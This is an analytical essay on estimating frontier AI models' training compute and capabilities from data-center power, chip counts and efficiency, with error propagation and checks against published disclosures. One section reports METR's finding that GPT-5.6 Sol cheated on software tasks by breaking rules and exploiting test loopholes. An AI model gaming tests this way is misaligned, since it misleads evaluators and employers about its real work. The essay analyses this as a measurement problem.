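Reinforcement learning changes the relation between loss and task performance because it rewards a model for completing tasks rather than predicting text. The effect varies by skill. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Two models with the same pre-training loss can therefore differ most in mathematics and following instructions, the skills developers now work hardest to improve.

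Developers can also use more computing when the model runs. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce several answers and choose the most common one. Ruan and colleagues tested the second method with five answers per question, which takes about five times the computing of one answer but no extra training compute. They could predict the gains for larger models from smaller models. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from longer reasoning in mathematics, programming and science, but ARC Prize notes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

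The remaining influence is the software around the model, often called scaffolding or a harness. It gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a way to run programs, and controls what information the model keeps from earlier steps. A developer can rewrite this software in days without further training of the model. Two cases from 2026 show how much these choices can matter.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

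ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. An AI agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra received two scores.

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost |
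|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chose to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Both scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark. More computing does not explain the difference, because the higher score cost less to achieve. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its score on the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved with both setups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Remembering its earlier work evidently helped it more than thinking for longer.

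For comparison, at the rate Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, ten times the training compute would raise a score of 62.7% to only about 79%. The rate for these games may differ, but the change of harness clearly mattered more than a typical error in the chip count.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect about five weeks earlier. Keeping the reasoning and condensing long histories had tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

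Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness is the better figure for comparing it with Sol, which scored 7.8%, because the harness is the same for all developers. Several reports, including one by TNW, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effect of a better model with that of better software. The 99.9% figure is more relevant for judging what people can do with Astra, since users can have the better software too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure in its opening claims.

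### GPT-5.6 Sol and three time horizons

The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) tested the model on a set of software tasks before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and defines cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes.

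METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but the post is hardly flattering to the company.)

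Which rule to use depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model is capable of might count some of the cheating as evidence of skill, though finding a loophole in a test doesn't show that the model could have done the task. Neither choice is a measurement error, and knowing more about Sol's training would not settle which rule to use.

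The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Under Ho and colleagues' formulas, it would take about 170 times the compute to produce that difference with training alone. The comparison is rough because they fitted the formulas to models with much shorter time horizons, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Longer tasks would narrow the interval around the 71 hours, but the figure would still depend on the choice of rule.

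### The estimate for the example campus

The scaling law gives the example run a loss of 1.76 or 1.86, depending on the constants, but it is hard to tell from either number what the model can do. A comparison with a known model is more useful. If another model of the same age used a tenth of the effective compute and scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, the campus's model should score about 69%. Its time horizon should be about four times as long as the other model's, or 2.8 to 5.5 times as long with the other values of k that Ho and colleagues found for particular Llama generations.

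The error factor of 6.4 for efficiency already covers part of the uncertainty in this last step. Mertens and colleagues measured efficiency by exam scores, so the spread in their results includes the scatter of those scores around the trend. Adding a separate error for that scatter would count it twice. But their data exclude reasoning models and don't cover harnesses, tools or cheating, so the observer has to allow for these separately.

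Better information about the campus cannot remove this part of the error. Astra's two scores came from one model with one training history, and so did Sol's three time horizons. Even an observer with the developer's record of every operation would still have had to choose between 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra, or between 11 and 270 hours for Sol. A forecaster therefore has to specify the task, the tools, the computing allowed during use and the scoring rule before anyone can check the prediction.

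## Combining the errors

Five inputs lead from the example campus to the effective compute of the model trained there, and each has an 80% error factor. These factors should be combined using their logarithms, because adding the factors themselves would make no sense and multiplying them would overstate the total error.

### Why the squared logarithms add

The whole calculation is one product:

effective compute = IT power × peak FLOP/s per watt × utilization × (share of the site × time) × relative efficiency

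The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. An input that is too high by a factor of 2 therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the logarithm of the result. If another input is too low by a factor of 2, it subtracts 0.69, and the two errors cancel.

The variance measures the size of such errors as the average of their squares. For two errors x and y on the logarithmic scale,

(x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy

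If the errors x and y are independent and each averages zero, the 2xy term in (x + y)² also averages zero, so the variance of the total error is the variance of x plus the variance of y. The same is true for any number of independent errors. The variances also add when one quantity is divided by another, because dividing by a number subtracts its logarithm and squaring removes the minus sign.

### From an interval to a standard deviation

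The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle and 90% lie within 1.645, so

standard deviation = ln(80% error factor) ÷ 1.28

standard deviation = ln(90% error factor) ÷ 1.645

For the power of a site, ln 1.4 is 0.336, which gives a standard deviation of 0.26.

Sources differ in which interval they report, so the observer has to convert the errors to the same interval before combining them. Epoch AI grades the compute figures in its list of models with 90% intervals: a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". As 80% error factors, these are 2.4, 6.0 and 14.5. Treating the factor of 10 as an 80% factor would make the standard deviation 28% too large.

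Some intervals are lopsided. For example, Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Dividing half the natural logarithm of 78 ÷ 30 by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.29, but this treats the interval as symmetrical on a log scale around 48% rather than 45%.

When all the factors are 80% factors, the 1.28 cancels out and the rule becomes

(ln k)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)² + ...

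where k is the error factor of the product and k₁, k₂ and so on are those of the inputs.

### The calculation for the example campus

The table applies this rule one input at a time. The last column gives the combined error factor for all inputs up to and including that row.

| Input | Estimate so far | 80% error factor | Squared logarithm | Share of variance | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
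| Power | 300 MW of IT power | 1.4 | 0.113 | 2% | 1.4 |
| Chips | 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at peak | 1.5 | 0.164 | 3% | 1.7 |
| Utilization | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s achieved | 1.3 | 0.069 | 1% | 1.8 |
| Share and duration | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute | 4 | 1.922 | 34% | 4.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute | 6.4 | 3.446 | 60% | 10.9 |

The squared logarithms add up to 5.71. The square root of that is 2.39, and e^2.39 is about 10.9. The 80% range for effective compute is therefore 1.0 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, about two orders of magnitude from end to end. The 80% range for training compute is narrower, at 2.4 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

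The estimate of the chips' achieved speed is accurate to within a factor of 1.8. Uncertainty about how the developer used the campus and how good its methods were accounts for 94% of the variance in the final estimate.

An observer who multiplied all five factors instead would get 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 4 × 6.4, or about 70 in each direction. The true value could be that far from the estimate, but this is much wider than an 80% range. Each input has a 10% chance of being above the top of its own range, so if the inputs are independent, all five would be above it in only one case in 100,000. Under the same assumptions, a factor of 70 in each direction covers about 98% of cases, so presenting it as an 80% range would make the estimate look over six times less precise than it is.

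### Which inputs are measured

All the central values are assumptions, because the campus is hypothetical. The error factors have better support in some cases than in others.

Epoch AI derived the factor of 1.4 for power from comparisons with reference values for real sites, and the 6.4 for efficiency comes from the spread among real models. Together, these two factors account for 62% of the variance. The 1.5 for chips, the 1.3 for utilization and the 4 for share and duration are judgments informed by published cases. The factor of 4 accounts for a third of the variance, far more than the other two judgments.

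Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses narrower ranges for similar quantities. It assumes that training runs last two to nine months and that one company can obtain 10% to 40% of the available power or chips. These ranges extend by factors of 2.1 and 2 on either side of their geometric midpoints. If both were 80% ranges, they would combine to a factor of 2.8, and the total error for the example campus would fall from a factor of 10.9 to 9.0. But Epoch AI attaches no probability to either range, and a company's share of the whole supply is easier to bound than a training run's share of one campus.

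Epoch AI's grades suggest a wider range. It normally uses "Speculative" for compute figures that rest almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported quantities such as hardware and training time, citing GPT-4 as an example. The campus estimate is of this kind. Using 14.5 instead of 4.5 for training compute would raise the total factor to 26. The grades are coarse, and the example assumes the observer knows that the campus hosted a flagship run, so 4.5 is defensible. It would be too small for an observer who didn't know that.

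### Changing one input at a time

The same rule shows how much the total error would change if the observer knew more or less about one input.

| Change | 80% error factor for effective compute |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The observer knows the power exactly | 10.7 |
| The observer knows the power, chips and utilization exactly | 10.1 |
| The observer knows the share and duration exactly | 7.0 |
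| The observer knows the efficiency within a factor of 3 | 6.5 |
| The observer knows the efficiency exactly | 4.5 |
| The power has an error factor of 2 | 11.8 |
| The reference model is a year older | 18 |
| The skill in question is mathematics | 20 |

Independent errors combine like the two short sides of a right triangle, with the total error as the long side. For the example campus, the error in the power is 0.34 and all the other errors together are 2.37, which gives a total of 2.39. A perfect reading of the site's electricity meter would remove the power error, but it would narrow the range for effective compute by only about 2% at each end. Even complete information about the hardware would leave a factor of 10 uncertainty in effective compute.

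The calculation also works for a poorly documented site, where raising the error factor for power from 1.4 to 2 increases the total only from 10.9 to 11.8. Power is still worth estimating carefully, because the estimate may serve other purposes. Someone who wants to know the load on the local grid needs only the first row of the earlier table, where power accounts for all of the error.

The choice of reference matters more. The error factor of 6.4 describes how far one model lies from what is typical of its developer and period. If an observer compares the campus's model with a single other model and knows only how much compute that other model used, its departure from what is typical adds a second error factor of 6.4, which raises the total to about 21. Comparing with the average of several models avoids most of this increase.

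### What the error means for an exam score

On MMLU-Pro, ten times the effective compute raises the log-odds of a score by 0.79, so a factor of 10.9 changes the log-odds by 0.82 in either direction. A predicted score of 50% therefore becomes a range of about 31% to 69%, and a predicted 90% becomes about 80% to 95%. These ranges do not yet include the effects of tools, scoring rules and other choices in measuring capability.

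The scores are also corrected for guessing. If every question had ten options, a corrected score of 50% would mean that the model answered 55% of the questions correctly, and the range of 31% to 69% would correspond to 38% to 72% answered correctly.

The slope is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.19 in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. This makes no difference when the reference model used about as much compute as the new one, but it matters more as the gap in compute grows. Suppose the reference model scored 50% with a hundredth of the new model's compute. The central prediction for the new model is 83%, and the uncertainty in the slope alone gives an 80% range of 75% to 89%.

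With the slope of 0.47 for larger models, the range around 50% becomes 33% to 67%, slightly narrower than with the original slope. Dividing the same score differences by the lower slope gives an efficiency factor of about 23 instead of 6.4, which raises the total error factor for effective compute to 32. But converting back into scores multiplies by the same lower slope, which cancels the increase in the efficiency factor and reduces the effect of the error in training compute.

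Effective compute is therefore an awkward unit for the final error. The error can be a factor of 11 or 32, depending on the slope, when the uncertainty about the exam score is nearly the same. An observer who mainly cares about scores should also give the range in scores, and should take the efficiency factor and the slope from the same regression.

### Errors with a common cause

If two errors are related, 2xy no longer averages zero. The rule needs an extra term,

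2 × ρ × ln k₁ × ln k₂

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. It runs from −1, when one is always low if the other is high, through 0 for unrelated errors to 1, when they always move together.

If the error in the share and duration of the run has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in algorithmic efficiency, the extra term is 2 × 0.5 × 1.39 × 1.86, or 2.57. This raises the sum from 5.71 to 8.29 and the total error factor from 10.9 to about 18. If the correlation is −0.5 instead, the total factor falls from 10.9 to 5.9.

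The errors in compute and efficiency could be positively or negatively correlated. A developer that devotes most of a campus to one run has a lot at stake, so it probably tests its methods more thoroughly beforehand, which would make the run more efficient. An observer who underestimated that run's compute would then tend to underestimate its efficiency too, which would be a positive correlation. For GPT-5, however, an outsider would have overestimated compute and underestimated efficiency, which fits a negative correlation. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of smaller models were somewhat more efficient, which also suggests a negative correlation, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The evidence is too weak to choose a number, so zero is a reasonable starting point, and the results for 0.5 and −0.5 show how much the combined error depends on that choice.

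Correlations between small errors matter much less. If the errors in power and chips always moved together, the total would rise only from 10.9 to 11.6.

Lower precision raises a chip's peak speed but tends to lower its utilization, which is measured as a share of that peak. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes a starting speed of about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the H100, which could represent 16-bit training at 50% utilization or 8-bit training at 25%. Drawing the number format and the utilization independently would exaggerate the uncertainty, because some draws would combine 8-bit training with 50% utilization, which is twice as fast.

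Even weak correlations between the errors at different sites matter when estimates are added together. Epoch AI puts the combined IT power of its 96 data centers at 15.1 GW. If each estimate had an independent error factor of 1.4 and the sites were all the same size, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving an 80% range of about 3.5% either way, or 0.5 GW. If shared assumptions gave every pair of sites a correlation of 0.2, the range would widen to about 17% either way. The real sites differ in size, so even with independent errors the range would be wider than 3.5%.

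### Gross errors and runs that never took place

The conversions between intervals and standard deviations assume that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. In practice, very large errors, such as the one in Epoch AI's first estimate for Fairwater, tend to be more common than that curve implies.

Suppose that one power estimate in 20 has an error factor of 4 because the observer misidentified the equipment, while the rest have the usual 1.4. The chance that the power is wrong by more than a factor of 2 then rises from about one in 120 to one in 30. This matters to anyone using the power estimate directly, but the total error factor for effective compute rises only to about 11.1 because the other errors are much larger.

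The shape of the curve matters little for the 80% range. If the error in share and duration were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, with the same 80% range, the total factor would be about 10 instead of 11. The shape matters far more for rare outcomes. With a bell curve, the error in share and duration would exceed a factor of 10 about 3% of the time, whereas with an even spread it never would.

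The case that does most damage to the simple rule is a campus that hosted no large run at all, since no error factor reaches down to zero. The observer can include it by giving it a probability of its own:

- With a 5% chance that no large run took place, the lower end of the 80% range falls from about an eleventh of the estimate to about a twentieth.
- With a 10% chance, the lower end falls to zero.

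The upper end barely changes in either case. Reporting "a 10% chance of no large run, and otherwise a factor of 11" is therefore much more informative than reporting a range that starts at zero.

### Hard limits

A bell curve on the logarithmic scale has no upper limit, but several of the inputs do. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, but with an estimate of 35% and a factor of 1.3, almost none of the curve lies above that limit. The problem is greater for the share of the campus, which accounts for a factor of 3 within the factor of 4. With an estimate of one half, about one value in five would be more than the whole campus.

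Shares above 100% make sense if the run also used other campuses. If the observer has good evidence that it didn't, the share cannot exceed 100%. The upper end of the range for effective compute then falls from about 11 times the estimate to about 9 times, while the lower end does not change. The range is no longer symmetrical, so a single error factor cannot describe it.

Checking the estimate against the site's total capacity can also reveal a mistake. If the whole campus would need two years to supply the upper end of the range for training compute, the observer has to reconsider the factor of 4, even if the calculation combined it carefully with the other factors.

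### Famous sites and missing sites

Observers study the sites that look largest, and a site can look largest partly because the observer has overestimated it. Suppose ten campuses have the same true power and each estimate has an error factor of 1.4. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 1.5 times too high, even though each estimate was unbiased before the observer picked out the highest.

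The effect is stronger for efficiency because the differences are larger. If an observer compares ten models trained with the same compute and uses the best one as the reference, that model will typically be about nine times as efficient as an average one. Assuming that the campus's model will be equally efficient would overstate its effective compute by the same factor. People are likely to make this mistake because the models with the best results are also the best known. A wider error factor would not correct it, because the error is nearly always in the same direction. The observer has to lower the estimate or choose the reference before looking at the scores.

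Selection also affects the error factors. Epoch AI could check its power estimates only at sites where it had other evidence, which is more available for large, well-known campuses. The 13 large American sites in its original database held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 190,000 each on average. An error factor based on such sites may be too small for an obscure site.

Missing sites need different arithmetic because they add to the total instead of multiplying it. A symmetrical error factor around the known total would put half of the probability below that total, but the true total can't be far below it if the estimates of the known sites are roughly right.

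### Simulating the whole chain

The observer can handle most of these complications with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. For the example campus, it would go as follows:

1. Write down the formula for effective compute, and decide what counts as the training run.
2. Give each input a probability distribution. For the power, this could be a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centered on 300 MW, with a standard deviation of 0.26.
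3. Specify any correlations, limits and special cases, such as a 10% chance that the campus hosted no large run.
4. Draw one value for every input and calculate the result. One draw might have 340 MW of power, 20% less peak speed per megawatt than estimated, 10% higher utilization, a share and duration 0.3 times the estimate, and an efficiency of 2.5. That gives about 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and sort the results from lowest to highest.
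6. Read off the result a tenth of the way up the list, the one in the middle and the one nine tenths of the way up. These are the ends of the 80% range and the median.

More draws make the answer more stable. With 1,000 draws, the ends of the example's range would typically shift by about 10% from one simulation to the next, compared with about 1% for 100,000 draws. More draws reduce only this simulation error and don't correct a bad assumption about the inputs.

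Scientists who calibrate instruments use the same method. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), works through its examples in three steps: formulating the problem, propagating the distributions and summarizing the result. One example is the calibration of a microwave power meter, done once with unrelated inputs and once with correlated ones. According to ISO/IEC (2008), which published the same guide, the method works for any formula with a single output and any input distributions. Inputs that depend on each other need a joint distribution, which describes how likely each combination of values is.

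The guide is mainly concerned with well-defined physical quantities, and training compute is one only after the observer has chosen a convention for what to count. A simulation that mixed totals with and without synthetic data would give a wide range, but part of that width would come from disagreement about the definition rather than uncertainty about the training run.

A simulation is unnecessary if all the errors are independent and follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, because it would give the same factor of 10.9, apart from sampling error. The observer needs a simulation when a share has a hard limit, when there is a real chance that the run never took place, or when several campuses or construction stages contribute to a sum. The simple rule cannot combine stages that opened at different times, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

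### Published models

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a simulation that covers the hardware part of the chain for whole companies. For OpenAI, the simulation starts from the company's own figure of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. This is probably IT power, but the simulation includes a 10% chance that it is facility power. In that case, it divides the figure by a value mostly between 1.1 and 1.7. Each draw also varies the rounding of the published figure, the power used by other equipment, and the delay between Nvidia's sales and the chips' first use.

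The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval extends down by a factor of 1.39 and up by a factor of 1.26, probably because the possibility that the power figure covers the whole facility can only lower the estimate. Averaging the two sides and converting to an 80% interval gives an error factor of about 1.24. The power and chip errors for the example campus combine to a larger factor, 1.7. This difference is reasonable because OpenAI disclosed its power, while an outside observer has to estimate the campus's. A company's fleet also contains a mix of chips, while a single building may hold only one generation, which the observer could misidentify.

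Epoch AI checked the result with a second model that converts OpenAI's spending on cloud computing into chips. For the end of 2025, it gave 1.64 million chips, close to the power model's estimate. For the end of 2024, the two models gave 506,000 and 384,000. Their 90% intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.29 for the spending model and 0.17 for the power model, so by the addition rule the difference between them should have a standard deviation of about 0.34. The actual difference is ln(506 ÷ 384), or 0.28, which is well within what chance would produce.

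The models for other companies use correlations and limits. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess what shares of Google's cloud and internal computing the laboratory uses. It draws the two shares with a correlation of 0.5, presumably because evidence that DeepMind gets more of one would suggest that it gets more of the other. For Meta, Epoch AI limits the AI laboratory's share to between 10% and 90% and assigns a 25% chance that the company was not yet using any rented capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges how much guesswork these shares involve.

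Epoch AI's study of compute thresholds extends the calculation to the training compute of the largest future runs. It varies utilization from 20% to 60%, as well as the price of computing and the length of the runs, and repeats the calculation 1,000 times to get its 80% ranges. It also changes one input at a time to see which matter. Hardware and run length have little effect on the predicted number of large models because each is uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, while investment in the largest run is uncertain by a factor of about 300 in 2030. Epoch AI acknowledges that the study leaves out interactions. For example, high investment might make chips improve faster, which would make long runs on old hardware less attractive.

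Epoch AI also used random sampling in its updated analysis of run lengths. It repeatedly sampled the trend in training time and the limit on how long a run can usefully last, both of which are uncertain, to get a range of dates when runs might stop getting longer.

None of these simulations goes all the way from a data center to a model's test score. The simulations of company fleets stop at the number of chips, before the two largest errors in the example arise, so their narrow intervals are a poor guide to how precisely an outsider could estimate what a company's next model will be able to do.

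## Checking estimates of training compute against what developers disclosed

The 80% error factor of 4.5 for the example run's training compute is based mostly on judgment. To test such a figure, someone has to estimate a real model's training compute before its developer publishes the true number. Good test cases are scarce, partly because the developers with the largest data centers disclose little.

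### Three routes to an estimate

Outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware and the time it ran, from the model's parameters and training data, or from its benchmark scores.

The hardware route uses the same formula we used for the example campus. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30%, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50% utilization would have given 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

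One method estimates training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the necessary details, because it doesn't have to guess hardware utilization.

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to compare these two routes. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, from early 2025, uses the model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens to estimate about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for about 55 days. The two are consistent if the chips achieved about 23% of their peak 8-bit throughput.

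That is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model, so Epoch AI rejected the suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its costs. The comparison doesn't test an outside estimate, because DeepSeek supplied both the chip time and the inputs to the operation count, but it adds a production run to the evidence that 35% is optimistic for 8-bit training. At 23%, the example run would have used about 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^27.

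### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how much the estimator had to assume. The grades are "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative", with 90% intervals of 3x, 10x and 31x. An estimate is Confident if the developer reported the details, or if the only gap is something like utilization. A larger gap makes it Likely. For example, MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold.

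One grade covers a model's training compute, parameters and dataset size, and it reflects the most uncertain of the three. The grade can therefore make the compute figure look less certain than it is.

The labels also differ between Epoch AI's pages. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, but its list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels the GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP "Low-precision". A factor of 31 in either direction would give a range from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a factor of 10 would give 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26. The wider range starts below the compute of DeepSeek-V2, a much smaller run, so the true value would be unlikely to fall outside it.

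### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores when a model's developer reveals almost nothing about training. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

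This method estimates how much compute a typical model would have needed to perform as well. It therefore overestimates the compute used by unusually efficient models and underestimates the compute used by inefficient ones. To limit this error, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method by removing a model from the data, refitting the curves, and estimating the removed model's compute. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

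| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
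| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

Epoch AI reports an average error of 2.2x, with a 90% interval from 1.1x to 5.0x. The plain average of the seven errors in the table is also 2.2, so the test seems to consist of these seven estimates for six models. Seven estimates are too few to show much about rare large errors. The estimate for Llama 3 405B went from too low to too high when the smaller models in its family were removed from the data, which shows how much the estimate depends on the models used for comparison.

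The largest error, for DeepSeek-V2, is of a kind one would expect. The model introduced a new attention mechanism, and DeepSeek's tests indicated large gains in performance. If the model really was unusually efficient, its better design would have made the compute estimate from the curves too high.

On a logarithmic scale, the seven errors correspond to an 80% error factor of about 2.9. That is smaller than the 4.5 for the example campus and much smaller than the 6.4 for differences in efficiency among models of the same age. The error may be smaller partly because Epoch AI excluded inefficient models and combined several benchmarks. The six test models had known compute, and closed models may differ from them.

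The benchmark route can't help an observer predict a model's scores, because it uses those scores as input. Epoch AI itself advises leaving compute estimates made this way out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores.

Epoch AI doesn't apply the benchmark method to reasoning models such as o1, because the curves would attribute the gains from longer reasoning to training compute. It lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10^25 FLOP but gives no number for them. Gemini 2.0 Pro isn't a reasoning model, but Epoch AI gives no number for it either, because newer algorithms would have made the estimate too high. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the benchmark method is of little use for them.

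### DeepSeek-R1, an estimate made before the disclosure

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. The company had said nothing about the cost of this extra training when Epoch AI estimated it. The first and largest stage produced a model called R1-Zero, and Epoch AI counted its operations as

steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

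The 8 is the number of operations per parameter and token, four for generating the answer and four for training on it. Generation normally takes two, but DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism roughly doubles that at the lengths involved. Figures in DeepSeek's paper indicated 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per answer. The paper did not state how many questions were used per step or how many answers were generated per question, so Epoch AI took values of 1,024 and 64 from DeepSeek's earlier work and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimate was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips were used as efficiently as in pre-training.

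DeepSeek gave its own figures eight months after the release, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also includes the cost breakdown.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate, early 2025 | DeepSeek's figure, September 2025 | Estimate ÷ disclosure |
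|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, chip-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 | 4.9 |
| R1-Zero, duration | 7 to 8 days | 8.3 days | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| R1-Zero, cost | about $1 million | $202,000 | 5.0 |
| All training after V3, cost | about $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 |

The 490,000 chip-hours follow from Epoch AI's operation count, its peak speed of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the H800, and 23% utilization.

Epoch AI got the duration nearly right by dividing the length of the answers by the speed at which DeepSeek served the finished model. Most of the error in chip-hours comes from the number of chips. Epoch AI noted that the computation would have kept DeepSeek's whole cluster of 2,048 H800s busy for about that long, but DeepSeek used only 512 of them. The number of chips used is also the largest source of uncertainty in the example campus's training compute.

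The estimate in FLOP was less accurate than the estimate in dollars. Epoch AI's figure of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP was impossible, because 512 chips running for 198 hours at the peak speed it used could do at most 5.5 × 10^23 operations. At the 23% utilization of pre-training, the true count would be about 1.3 × 10^23, and Epoch AI's estimate would be too high by a factor of 4.9. At the 10% more typical of reinforcement learning, the true count would be 5.5 × 10^22, and the estimate would be too high by a factor of 11.

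It may have been further off than that. For a smaller model trained in a similar way, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 for R1-Zero. If R1-Zero also used 512, and the other assumptions were right, the operation count was 128 times too high. Utilization would then have been below 1%, and the overestimates of operations and utilization would have largely canceled out in the estimate of chip-hours.

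Epoch AI estimated that the whole process after V3 cost $1 million. It could have doubled that figure to allow for a second round of reinforcement learning, but it suspected that the batch size it had assumed was too large and that the second round was cheaper than the first. Both suspicions were reasonable, and the second was correct, since DeepSeek reports 41,000 chip-hours for that round. Doubling would have made the estimate 6.8 times too high instead of 3.4 times.

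DeepSeek's figures are good evidence, but they are unaudited. Peer reviewers can check whether the figures are consistent with each other, and they mostly are. For example, 512 chips times 198 hours is about 101,000 chip-hours. However, the paper describes the second round as both "about 4 days" and "roughly 80 hours", and 4 days is a fifth longer than 80 hours. The dollar amounts assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI had also used.

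The size of the error also depends on what counts as the training run. Epoch AI's total for R1-Zero, including V3's pre-training, is 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only 14% to 19% too high, depending on how little compute the reinforcement learning took. Leaving out pre-training can also make a model look far cheaper than it was, as in the headline of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the underlying model, which makes the total more than 20 times as large.

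### Two incompatible figures for GPT-4.5

Two estimates of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ widely, and no disclosure settles which is closer. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending used ranges for the number of chips and days of training. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The geometric midpoint, 2.6 × 10^26, is four times the figure on the list, and even the bottom of the range is nearly twice that figure.

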